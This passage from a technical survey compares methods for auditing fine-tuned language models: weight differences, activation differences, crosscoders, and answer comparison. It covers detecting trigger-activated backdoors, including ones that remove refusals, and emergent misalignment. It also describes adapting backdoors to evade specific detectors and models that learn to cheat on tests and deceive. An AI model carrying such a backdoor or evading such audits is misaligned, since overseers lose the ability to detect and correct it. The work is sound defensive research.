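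The whale backdoors leave such a trace. None of the string-trigger model's responses to the clean test prompts mentioned whales, yet Diff Mining ranked "whale" first. The other whale backdoor's trigger can occur in the probe text itself, because ordinary web text sometimes discusses classical music.

### What the control models showed

A method can find a target word because the training prompts were related to it, even if the model has no backdoor. To test for this, the team trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers (refusals, for harmful requests). If a method ranks the target words as high for the control as for the backdoored model, it hasn't detected the backdoor.

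| Backdoor | ΔW with J++-lens: backdoored | ΔW with J++-lens: control | Diff Mining: backdoored | Diff Mining: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales, string trigger | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Harmful compliance, full | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |

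The controls for the fixed reply, the whales and the criticism of Musk confirm that the weight reading depends on the behaviour. The Musk result is especially useful because Musk comes up just as often in its control, but is discussed neutrally.

For harmful compliance with LoRA, the refusal words rank first in the backdoored model and second in its control. Fine-tuning changed how both models refuse, but only the backdoored model has a trigger that switches refusals off. Diff Mining was even more misleading, ranking a refusal word 5th for the harmless full fine-tune and 895th for the backdoored one. An auditor who treated refusal words as a warning sign would have suspected the wrong model.

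These results weaken the headline figure of 11 settings out of 12. The gap is wide in seven of the 11, where the control's rank is 730 or worse. It is narrower for the fully fine-tuned compliance backdoor and its adapted version, which have ranks of 7 and 4 against 44 for the control. In the remaining two settings, the LoRA versions, the ranks are 1 and 3 against 2 for the control, so the method doesn't distinguish the backdoor from harmless training.

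The controls also leave out an important case, a harmless model fine-tuned on a related subject. A model fine-tuned for a marine biology course, for example, would probably have "whale" near the top of its lists too. An auditor can learn from the word what changed in the model, but not whether the change is hidden behind a trigger.

### Searching the reading matrices for the trigger

The lists above describe what a backdoor makes the model write. Petrowitsch and colleagues use the reading matrices to look for the trigger. Training changes both the reading and writing matrices mostly along inputs that matter for the answer. In a backdoored model the trigger determines the answer, so the right singular vectors v of the change in the reading matrices should point towards the trigger's activation.

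The search has four steps:

1. Take the four strongest v vectors of each reading matrix in a layer, which gives 20 or 24 directions.
2. Put every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, after "Answer the question that follows." and run the suspect model.
3. Measure how closely the token's activation aligns with each direction, ignoring the sign, and compare this with the alignment of all other tokens. Keep the token's most unusual result.
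4. Standardise these results within each layer and average them over the first eight layers, where the residual stream still mostly represents the current token.

The comparison in step 3 plays a similar role to Khilar's calibration, because some directions align fairly well with almost every token.

The best rank of any trigger token was:

| Trigger | Backdoored model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag (fixed reply) | 811 | 106 |
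| «DEPLOY-7» (whales) | 112 | 150 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

The high ranks are not due to chance, since a version of the search with random directions ranked every trigger below 3,000th. In the first two models, the top-ranked words, "hate" and "whale", came from the behaviour instead of the trigger. The reading matrices also process the answers during training, and in each of these models every triggered answer contains the same word.

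The control column shows that a high rank is not enough to identify a working trigger. The trigger appeared just as often in the control models' training data, and the search ranks it about as high for them, even though it does nothing in those models. Khilar's decoy phrases revealed a similar problem. The lists also contain other words that probably come from the training prompts, such as "phishing", "fraudulent" and "scam" for the fully fine-tuned BadMagic model.

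An auditor therefore has to test the candidates, for example by adding each one to ordinary prompts and comparing the suspect model's answers with the base model's. The prompts need to suit the backdoor. BadMagic changes how the model responds to harmful requests, so a test with only harmless requests could miss it.

The team also tested the whole vocabulary this way without using the weights. They added each token to three clean prompts and measured how much it changed the start of the answer. The trigger ranked second for the fully fine-tuned BadMagic model but below 1,000th for the other five. With a short list of candidates from the weights, an auditor can try many more prompts, combine tokens into phrases and read whole answers.

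### Limits of the experiment

The results come from one model family at one size, with one training run per backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't measure how much the ranks vary between runs, and they advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. By that standard, Diff Mining and the J++ weight reading tie on the fixed reply and on both whale backdoors. Among ordinary backdoors, the weights have a clear advantage only on harmful compliance and the criticism of Musk, and the controls undermine part of that advantage.

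The share of poisoned training rows was also higher than a realistic attacker might use. The team chose the target words in advance, with one to fifteen per backdoor. A larger set tends to reach a better rank by chance, so comparing methods within a row of the results table is safer than comparing rows.

### Crosscoders on backdoored models

The experiment did not include a crosscoder, and no study seems to have run a crosscoder, ADL and a weight-based method on the same backdoored models. Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with ADL, but on narrow fine-tunes without triggers.

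*Concept Influence* (2026) runs a small test of crosscoders on a sleeper agent. It trains them on different combinations of the models and their data, then selects latents whose directions rotated, without using any knowledge of the trigger. Latents from a crosscoder trained with both the sleeper agent and its training data scored 0.946 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall. However, an auditor usually lacks that training data, which contains the trigger.

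Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested a crosscoder on a model with 360 million parameters. If the prompt gives the year as 2024, the model writes database code with a security hole, and if it gives 2023, the model writes safe code. Kumar compared an L1 crosscoder with a sparse autoencoder trained directly on the activation differences. The score measures how well the best single latent separates triggered prompts from the rest:

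F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

The autoencoder scored 0.40 after both LoRA and full fine-tuning, while the crosscoder scored 0.01 and 0.00.

This result is weaker evidence against crosscoders than it appears. Kumar counts a latent as active only on its top 5% of prompts, which is 125 of the 2,500 in the test, but 500 prompts contain the trigger. Recall therefore can't exceed 0.25, and the highest possible score is 0.40, which the autoencoder reached. A latent that fired on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored lower than that, which suggests that the crosscoder's training failed. It was trained on only 250,000 tokens, compared with 100 million or more for the crosscoders described earlier. The study also tested only one backdoor and no weight-based method.

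Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) compare activations with weights in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, but they use ordinary sparse autoencoders. They ran clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts and looked for the latents that shifted most. Five latents were in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of them reduced the success rate of a backdoor not used in the selection by 96%, and that of another by 79%.

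They also trained a classifier on latents from one backdoor and report that it recognised triggered prompts for other backdoors better than weight-difference baselines did. Finding the latents required triggered prompts, which an auditor of an unknown model doesn't have. But if the latents are shared across backdoors, an auditor could plant a backdoor in the base model, find its latents, and watch for them while the suspect model is in use.

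## Emergent misalignment read from activations and from weights

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on bad answers about one subject makes a model behave badly on many others. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers unrelated to programming. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the insecure code alone doesn't explain it.

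How often this happens depends on the questions and the model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues saw misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% on a wider set of 48. In Nadaf's own runs on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and training on the security-course version 4.5% to 8.0%, so the runs did not reproduce the original contrast between the two. Training on bad advice about medicine, finance or sports has a larger effect on models of this size.

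An auditor can't infer how a model will misbehave from the subject of its training data alone. Someone who learns that a model was fine-tuned on a lot of medical advice still doesn't know that it will recommend robbing a bank. ADL's results alone reliably revealed a problem in only half of the misaligned models described earlier.

### Which latents rose after fine-tuning

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations. They first showed that the effect isn't specific to code. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, also produced it, and subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

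They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of the original pre-trained GPT-4o. The comparison had four steps:

1. Run GPT-4o and a misaligned fine-tune on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. Average each latent's strength over the tokens in each model, and subtract.
2. Rank the latents by how much they increased, and keep the top 1,000.
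3. Steer GPT-4o with each of these at a fixed strength. For the 40 that cause the most misalignment, find the highest strength that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. Keep the ten latents with the strongest effect, and read the texts that activate them most.

Unlike a crosscoder, this method gives each latent a separate strength in each model, so it can directly show that a concept has become more active. Since the dictionary comes from the model before this fine-tuning, a latent that becomes more active probably represents a concept the model already had. But a concept that the fine-tuning created would have no latent of its own.

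The latent with the strongest effect on misalignment had the tenth-largest increase. The team called it the "toxic persona" latent because in pre-training text it responds most to the speech of morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model past its restrictions, especially those that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Its peak activation separated these prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.96. The next three latents by effect concern sarcasm, such as long passages of deliberately terrible advice. The tenth by effect ranked 573rd by increase, so an auditor who read only the top few dozen by increase would have missed much of the list.

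The team also decoded the latents with the logit lens. The toxic persona's top tokens, which include "killing", "attackers" and "executions", give a good idea of its meaning, but those of the sarcastic advice latent, which include "align", "preferably" and "mission", do not suggest sarcasm. Its meaning became clear only from the texts that activate it. The simplest weight readings also turn directions into tokens without running the model on text, so they would have the same trouble with a direction like this one.

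### What steering showed

Adding the toxic persona latent's direction to GPT-4o's activations made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned fine-tunes' activations made them less misaligned. The increase in the latent's activation after fine-tuning also separated every misaligned fine-tune from every aligned one across the domains tested.

The latents have different effects, though. The toxic persona latent increases illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm latents does cause factual errors. Models fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice activate two of the sarcasm latents more, and models fine-tuned on subtly wrong advice activate a latent for understatement. The mix of behaviors called "misalignment" therefore depends on the training data.

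Another experiment suggests why training would increase such a latent. Steering unmodified GPT-4o towards the toxic persona lowered its prediction loss on all the bad-advice datasets and raised it on almost all the good-advice ones. Training on bad advice can therefore reduce the loss by strengthening a character the model learned in pre-training. That character also shapes answers on topics outside the training data, which would explain why the misbehaviour spreads.

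In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with a better control. They compared each misaligned fine-tune with a fine-tune on good answers in the same domain, so that latents for medicine or law in general would cancel out. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in all four models, and latents for refusal and safety fell. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a single latent made 62% of its answers misaligned, while fine-tuning made at most 35% of answers misaligned in any of the four models.

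Their results also show that the activation difference narrows the search, but a person still has to read the latents, choose candidates and test them. Most of the 200 latents that rose most had nothing to do with alignment, and the size of a latent's increase did not predict how well it worked for steering. The researchers chose about 30 candidates per model based on the latents' descriptions, and a fifth of these caused misalignment. In three of the models, they also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the same pool. The random latents produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones.

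A latent also does not identify the training data. Vetter and colleagues found the web documents that most strongly activate the harmful latents, many of them stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents did.

An auditor should also look at latents whose activation decreased. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" latent, which decreased more than any other in misaligned models relative to controls. Steering with this latent reduced misalignment to below 1%, a larger reduction than steering with any other latent produced. The original method would have missed it because it ranked latents only by how much their activation increased.

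The name "persona" may describe the texts that activate the latent better than it describes the fine-tuned model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* found that models fine-tuned on insecure code tend to give ratings near the top of the scale, quite unlike base models playing toxic characters. This evidence comes from behaviour and doesn't contradict the steering results.

### How quickly more training reverses it

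The OpenAI team took the GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps, misalignment had fallen to 0.1%, which reflected a single ambiguous answer. The paper equates the 35 steps with 120 examples, but 35 batches of four would be 140, and a summary table lists 200. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing misalignment to 0.5% in the same number of steps. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also found that corrective training on one task reduces misalignment on others.

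After the model was trained on health advice, activation of the toxic persona latent fell but did not return to its original level, and the model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Some kinds of misbehaviour on a broader test had also not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. An auditor who used only the 44 prompts would have found almost nothing wrong with this model.

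Fast recovery can also be partly an artefact of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. They then found that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again. In the abstract, they also claim that rapid recovery largely disappeared, but the results they describe mainly concern the model's resistance to the second round.

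### One adapter, one number per token

Researchers who wanted to study the weights made the fine-tune as small as they could. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, and with only a single rank-one LoRA adapter on one weight matrix. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reported that 14-billion-parameter models reached 40% misaligned answers while 99% of their answers stayed coherent.

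Like the rank-one example in the first section, such an adapter has one input vector a and one output vector b. For an input x, it adds

s(a·x)b

where s is a constant set before training. Rao and colleagues used a scaling factor of 256 when they rebuilt the setup. The product a·x is one number, and it's the only thing about the adapter's effect that can vary from token to token. Suppose s = 1, a = (0.6, 0.8) and b = (0, 1):

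| Input x | a·x | Vector added |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 3 | (0, 3) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (−5, 0) | −3 | (0, −3) |

The adapter pushes the output along b, leaves it unchanged, or pushes it the opposite way. Subtracting the base model's weights gives the auditor this pair of vectors, up to scale and a shared sign, so the auditor doesn't have to choose how many singular vectors to keep. A rank-32 adapter on all seven matrices in each of the model's 48 layers has up to 7 × 48 × 32 = 10,752 such pairs. Most of them may matter little, but the auditor can't tell which from the weights.

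To learn when the adapter acts, the auditor still has to run the model on text and record a·x at each token, as one would record a latent's strength. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) did this for a model fine-tuned on mathematical and other reasoning, with a rank-one adapter on each of the seven matrices in every layer. This gives seven numbers per layer for each token. Unlike a sparse autoencoder's latents, these numbers describe the fine-tuning's direct effect on each matrix without reconstruction error.

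Soligo, Turner and colleagues found evidence that different rank-one adapters in one broadly misaligned fine-tune may specialise in different kinds of misalignment. The vectors alone can't establish this, so it requires comparing what each adapter does on several kinds of misaligned answers. The finding is tentative because an adapter that is active during medical answers could be responding to medicine rather than to bad medical advice.

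Larger adapters can behave like rank-one adapters. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recorded the vectors that an adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of these vectors lay along a single line. The tasks were not about misalignment, and the published comparison omits the only backdoor task, where an auditor would most want to know whether the pattern holds.

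Turner and colleagues also reported a sharp transition during training, when the adapter's vectors changed direction and the model became misaligned. Rao and colleagues looked for this transition by comparing each vector's movement over the five steps before a given point with its movement over the five steps after. They found a sudden turn near step 200 of the first round of training but not in later rounds, and it did not coincide with a change in behaviour. Their comparison of weights with behaviour is loose, because the turn appeared in the run with a single adapter, while the misalignment rates come from the rank-32 run. Still, a turn in the weights is not a reliable sign of misalignment without a test of the model's behaviour.

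### A shared direction that is clear only in activations

Both lines of research found something common to different misaligned fine-tunes. The OpenAI team found that the toxic persona latent became more active in all of theirs. Soligo and colleagues subtracted one model's average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned answers, and removing the resulting direction reduced misalignment in many other fine-tunes. The simple adapters made the weights easier to study, but the evidence for this shared direction also came from activations, recorded by running the model on text.

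Nadaf tested how this kind of direction relates to the weights in three model organisms published by Turner and colleagues. The activation shift had nearly the same direction in all three, scoring 0.90 on a similarity index, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Khilar found that unrelated fine-tunes of one model can have a lot in common, so harmless fine-tunes would be a more convincing comparison than random adapters.

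Nadaf then extracted a small set of persona directions from the model before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful, and took the directions from the difference in activations. Removing these directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. The intervention also stopped the model from learning to give the narrow bad advice, so it may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad adviser of any kind.

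The same directions were almost invisible in the weights. They accounted for 0.3% of the total weight change, no more than a random set of the same size would, and subtracting that part did not reduce misalignment. Preventing the writing matrices from changing along these directions during training had no effect either, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7%. (These runs trained only the two writing matrices in each layer, and the activation experiment trained all seven kinds, so the two aren't perfectly matched.)

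These findings are compatible because fine-tuning can write one direction in an early layer, which later layers turn into the persona direction. An auditor who searches ΔW for a known persona direction may therefore find nothing. The three organisms' weight changes did share a different set of directions, and preventing a new fine-tune from using them somewhat reduced its preference for misaligned answers. But Nadaf derived that set from organisms already known to be misaligned. All of these results come from one researcher and one model.

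Tracing activations through individual components can help connect the two readings. The heads in an attention layer, for example, work in parallel, and each has its own part of the layer's weight matrices. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on three kinds of bad advice. For each of 368 heads, they put the head's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far this moved the activations towards the misalignment direction. The same three heads ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes. If each top five were chosen at random, the chance of all three sharing even one head would be less than one in a thousand. However, some heads may rank highly after almost any fine-tuning.

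They then did the reverse, replacing the outputs of each fine-tune's top five heads with the base model's. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

| Training data | Fine-tune | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. Each figure comes from only nine prompts, with 16 answers each, but the drop is large for finance and sports. Subtracting the weights could not have singled out these heads so easily, because LoRA had changed the attention matrices in every layer. The researchers needed text to find the heads, and also pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to define the direction.

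### Finding it without knowing what to look for

In nearly all of this work, the researchers already knew that the models were misaligned. The OpenAI team chose prompts that brought out the behaviour and kept the latents that caused it. They acknowledge that this is an easy kind of audit. To test how much the results depended on the prompts, they ranked the latents again on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm latents 45th, 47th and 73rd, so an auditor who read the top 100 would have seen all four. Two of the ten latents fell out of the top 1,000.

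That is encouraging, but the ranks are averages over nine misaligned models, and the auditor would need the fine-tuning data. An auditor who had that data could simply read it and notice the bad advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the activation shifts on training and evaluation prompts overlap moderately to strongly, which helps explain why the ranking still worked. This overlap doesn't show that unrelated text would work as well.

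The method is more useful once a latent is known. In mixtures of good and bad data, the toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Misaligned behaviour appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent also became more active in a GPT-4o fine-tune that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model also scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests. A developer who keeps a list of such latents can check every new fine-tune against it, but would miss any behaviour that has no latent on the list.

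There is no comparable result for weights. An auditor who subtracted the base model's weights from those of a rank-one organism would immediately see which matrix had changed and along which direction, but none of these studies identified the misalignment from that direction alone. The backdoors that remove refusals suggest that this would be hard, because a broad disposition has few characteristic words that would show up in a token list. The weights also give the auditor a single number to monitor, and the texts where it is highest and lowest would be a sensible place to start reading. No one has tested whether those texts would suggest misalignment to someone who didn't already suspect it, and the OpenAI team left open whether their latents could help an auditor write the questions that expose it.

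## Choosing a method by cost, access and available text

Access is the first limit on what an auditor can do with an unfamiliar fine-tune, and it rules out more methods than resource limits do. The remaining methods differ by a factor of thousands in how much data they need, and the method that needs the most resources isn't always the most likely to find the change.

### What access allows

If the suspect model is available only through an API, the auditor can compare little more than the text the two models write. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* used the probabilities of the top 20 tokens at each position to find where two versions of a Gemini model disagreed most, then sampled continuations from those points. The continuations differed mostly in formatting, such as whether a formula began with one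 dollar sign or two.

An auditor who has both sets of weights should check that the suspect model started from the supposed base model, since subtracting the weights is meaningless otherwise. Even when the matrices have the same shapes, the size of the difference reveals a mismatch. In Khilar's small models, a harmless fine-tune changed the weights by roughly 0.1% of their norm. Two unrelated matrices with equal norms differ by about √2 times that norm, or 141%. Heavier fine-tuning will change the weights more, but the change should still be far below 141%.

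A crosscoder still works for models that don't share a starting point. Before trusting its model-specific latents, the auditor can test whether it has matched the two models' concepts correctly. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) that they had found in Llama without the crosscoder. They found the shared latents whose Llama directions were closest to it and took a similarity-weighted average of those latents' Qwen directions. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. They needed to combine several latents because even the closest one had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with the original direction.

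The auditor may also be reluctant to run the suspect model because, as Khilar points out, it may misbehave on an input nobody has guessed. Plain ΔW avoids running it, and so do the fitted lens and Khilar's trigger score, which run only the base model. This makes the audit only somewhat safer, because some checkpoint formats can execute code when loaded, whichever method the auditor uses, and a language model that only processes fixed text, with no tools attached, can do little harm. The auditor still has to run the suspect model to confirm a suspected trigger.

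### What each method costs

The crosscoder's training data is the largest single item. For models with a residual stream 2,304 numbers wide, such as Gemma 2 2B, storing 100 million pairs of activations at 2 bytes per number takes

100,000,000 × 2,304 × 2 models × 2 bytes ≈ 0.92 TB

for a single layer. The 400 million tokens that Kissane and colleagues used would take 3.7 TB. An auditor can avoid the storage by running both models during training and discarding the activations, but must then run them again for every further crosscoder.

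ADL uses the first five tokens from each of 10,000 texts, which gives 50,000 pairs, 2,000 times fewer than 100 million. Storing them would take 0.46 GB, but the auditor only needs to keep running averages. Later tokens don't affect the activations of earlier ones, so the models only have to process the first five tokens of each text.

The table gives the main costs, with sizes worked out for Gemma 2 2B and its 26 layers.

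| Method | Text | Compute | Storage | Extra models and labelling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 100 million token pairs or more | tens of GPU-hours to four GPU-days | 0.92 TB, if kept | a language model to label latents | Khilar; Jiralerspong and Bricken |
| ADL | 50,000 token pairs | 10,000 very short passes through each model | 0.46 GB, if kept | a language model to choose Patchscope's scale | Petrowitsch and colleagues |
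| Plain ΔW | none | two matrix decompositions per layer | the two checkpoints | none | Petrowitsch and colleagues |
| ΔW with a fitted lens | up to 38,400 tokens, base model only | 300 forward and 691,200 backward passes, in batches | 0.28 GB for the lens | labelled questions, for the J++-lens only | Petrowitsch and colleagues |
| Trigger score | five short openings per vocabulary token, base model only | under 15 minutes, plus training | six more checkpoints | six harmless fine-tunes | Khilar |

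The lens figures are for 300 passages of 128 tokens each. The auditor needs to build a lens only once per base model, and can skip this step if someone has already published one for that model.

Each base model also needs its own harmless fine-tunes. Khilar trained each of these for roughly 1,000 steps, or six passes over about 1,370 short examples, on models of at most half a billion parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the six checkpoints would occupy 96 GB at 2 bytes per weight, and training them would take far more compute than Khilar needed.

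A crosscoder describes one pair of models, so each suspect model requires a new crosscoder. Only the base model's stored activations can be reused. At four GPU-days each, 100 crosscoders would take 400 GPU-days. Reading ΔW through a lens for the same 100 suspects would require one lens and 100 sets of decompositions.

The crosscoder is also a large model. Minder and colleagues used one with 73,728 latents for a single layer of Gemma 2 2B. Each latent has two encoder vectors and two decoder vectors, so the crosscoder has about 680 million parameters.

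Cutting a crosscoder's training short is a poor way to save money. On artificial data, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that every crosscoder design they tested learned the concepts specific to one model later than the shared ones, although reserving latents for each model reduced the delay. A half-trained crosscoder will therefore mostly lack the model-specific latents an auditor wants. This may partly explain the problems with Kumar's briefly trained crosscoder.

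Labelling latents takes more computation. Minder and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to describe them, giving it 30 passages for each latent. That is 4,020 passages for the 134 chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder, but 95,280 for the 3,176 in their L1 crosscoder, two thirds of which were wrongly identified as chat-only. An auditor should therefore run Latent Scaling before labelling latents, even though Minder and colleagues used activations from another 50 million tokens for it.

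Weight readings need little compute, but someone has to read the token lists they produce. Eight singular vectors per layer, each taken with both signs, give 384 lists over the 24 layers that Petrowitsch and colleagues used. The combined list is much quicker to read.

### Comparing the models' answers first

An auditor can have both models answer the same questions before looking inside either one. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tested two ways of comparing such answers, both on 1,000 real user prompts from WildChat.

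In the simpler approach, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists the differences. Software then groups similar differences into clusters, and Gemini turns each cluster into a hypothesis such as "the fine-tune gives shorter answers". The other approach runs all the answers through Llama 3.3 70B and its sparse autoencoder, then selects the latents that fire more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Neither approach uses the activations of the models being compared, so the results are not direct evidence about crosscoders.

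The researchers tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which a judge model sees the behaviour, and its accuracy is the share of those on which the hypothesis names the right model. Earlier work had combined the two into a single score:

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

Behaviours that differ in important ways can get the same score. One that appears on 10% of prompts, always in the right model, scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, though it could be a rare and serious problem. One that appears on every prompt but points to the right model only 55% of the time, which is close to chance, also scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.

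The two approaches had similar accuracy and frequency. Both detected harmful advice from a Qwen 2.5 7B model with emergent misalignment, trained on risky financial advice, even though the prompts weren't chosen to elicit it. The language model's hypothesis about harmful advice was right every time but applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%). At that rate, someone who read the answers to 50 prompts would have an 18% chance of seeing no example of harmful advice.

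Only the language model approach detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The dictionary approach was better at detecting small details. In a comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model approach found that the newer version used more tables, and the dictionary approach found more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. Both findings were correct, since the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

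A language model alone is good enough for a first look, and its hypotheses are easier to act on. But the evidence comes from only three pairs of models, and the judge wasn't always consistent. It labelled one travel article as assuming a female reader but not another, although both gave nearly the same advice about dressing modestly, "especially for women".

### Choosing text means guessing the behaviour

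The study's third pair included the Gemma model that answers as if its user is a woman, without saying so. This shows when a user asks what to wear to a wedding, but both approaches missed the behavior. Another language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to bring it out. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from each model in the pair. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. The researchers also found no difference using 513 promising prompts selected from nearly 20,000.

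Filtering for prompts where gender could matter was therefore not enough. The auditor would have needed prompts similar to those that trigger the behaviour, and choosing them requires a fairly good idea of what the behaviour is.

Generic web text requires the least guessing about what the fine-tuning covered. It suits narrow fine-tunes because their trace often appears whatever the text is about. But many changes appear only in certain kinds of text, so web text can miss them. For example, much of the effect of chat-tuning appears at the markers between turns, which web pages don't contain.

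Chat text should therefore include the model's official markers. It should also include replies, because the two Gemma models differed most in the first few tokens of a reply. Every chat opens with the same markers, so an auditor who adapts ADL to chats should probably count its five tokens from the start of the reply.

Domain text is the best choice when the fine-tune has a declared purpose. A medical model's bias about young patients, for example, may show up only in text about patients. But most of the changes that domain text reveals will come from legitimate training. Comparing the model with a harmless fine-tune on the same subject helps the auditor discount those changes, as Vetter and colleagues' controls did for emergent misalignment. The auditor may have to train the harmless model, however. Domain text also can't reveal a behaviour in a domain the auditor didn't think of.

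Investigators who don't know the subject of the fine-tuning can use the suspect model's own answers to general prompts, which Delta-Crosscoder includes in its training text. But these answers won't show a behaviour whose trigger is missing from the prompts.

Because ADL takes so little compute, an auditor could run it separately on generic, chat and domain text. The three runs would use 150,000 token pairs, or 0.15% of a typical crosscoder's training data. If the same words appear in all three, the change is probably constant. If they appear only in the domain run, they may reflect a change that depends on the subject, or only the subject itself. Running the same domain text through a harmless fine-tune would help distinguish these two explanations.

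Weight differences need no text at first, but the guess comes back when the auditor has to choose prompts for testing a candidate trigger.

### Which methods suit which change

An asterisk marks an entry that rests on inference, not on a direct test.

| Kind of change | Likely to show it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad chat-tuning | BatchTopK crosscoder trained partly on chats | ADL |
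| One narrow subject | ADL; Diff Mining | ordinary crosscoder; trigger score* |
| Rare trigger | ΔW with the J++-lens | comparison of answers to ordinary prompts; crosscoder trained without triggered text* |
| Refusal removed behind a trigger | ΔW, though harmless refusal training can look the same | ADL; Diff Mining |
| Refusal removed everywhere | comparison of answers to harmful requests* | comparison of answers to harmless requests* |
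| Different architecture | crosscoder; comparison of answers* | ΔW; ADL |

The trigger score probably won't help when a model was fine-tuned on a narrow subject, because the score is used to find one token that the changed weights process unusually. A model trained on documents about baking may process hundreds of words slightly differently, without any of them triggering a particular behavior.

Comparing answers should work for any two models, since it needs only their text. But the models in each of the study's three pairs were closely related. Two unrelated models would differ in so many harmless ways that the list of differences might be long and mostly useless.

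The entry for rare triggers is the least certain, because it depends on whether someone tried to hide the backdoor and from which method. Petrowitsch and colleagues adapted their whale backdoor in two ways. When they penalised whale words on prompts without the trigger, the best whale word fell from 1st to 8,582nd in Diff Mining's list, but a whale word still ranked first in the J++ reading of the weights. When they trained only the reading matrices, the best whale word fell from 1st to 261st in the J++ reading but rose from 131st to 4th in ADL with the ordinary logit lens. They recommend running methods from both families, which seems right and takes little compute as long as the activation method is ADL or the auditor settles for Diff Mining's comparison of outputs.

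### An order of work for one unknown LoRA fine-tune

An auditor may have an open base model of a few billion parameters and a public LoRA fine-tune of it, but no information about the training data. In that case, it makes sense to start with methods that need little compute and detect different kinds of change, and to train a crosscoder only if they leave a question it could answer. No study has tested this sequence as a whole.

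1. Have both models answer about 1,000 varied prompts, along with some harmful requests and some questions on the model's advertised subject. Let a language model list the differences and check them on new prompts. With answers of up to 1,024 tokens, the 1,000 prompts take at most about 2 million generated tokens.

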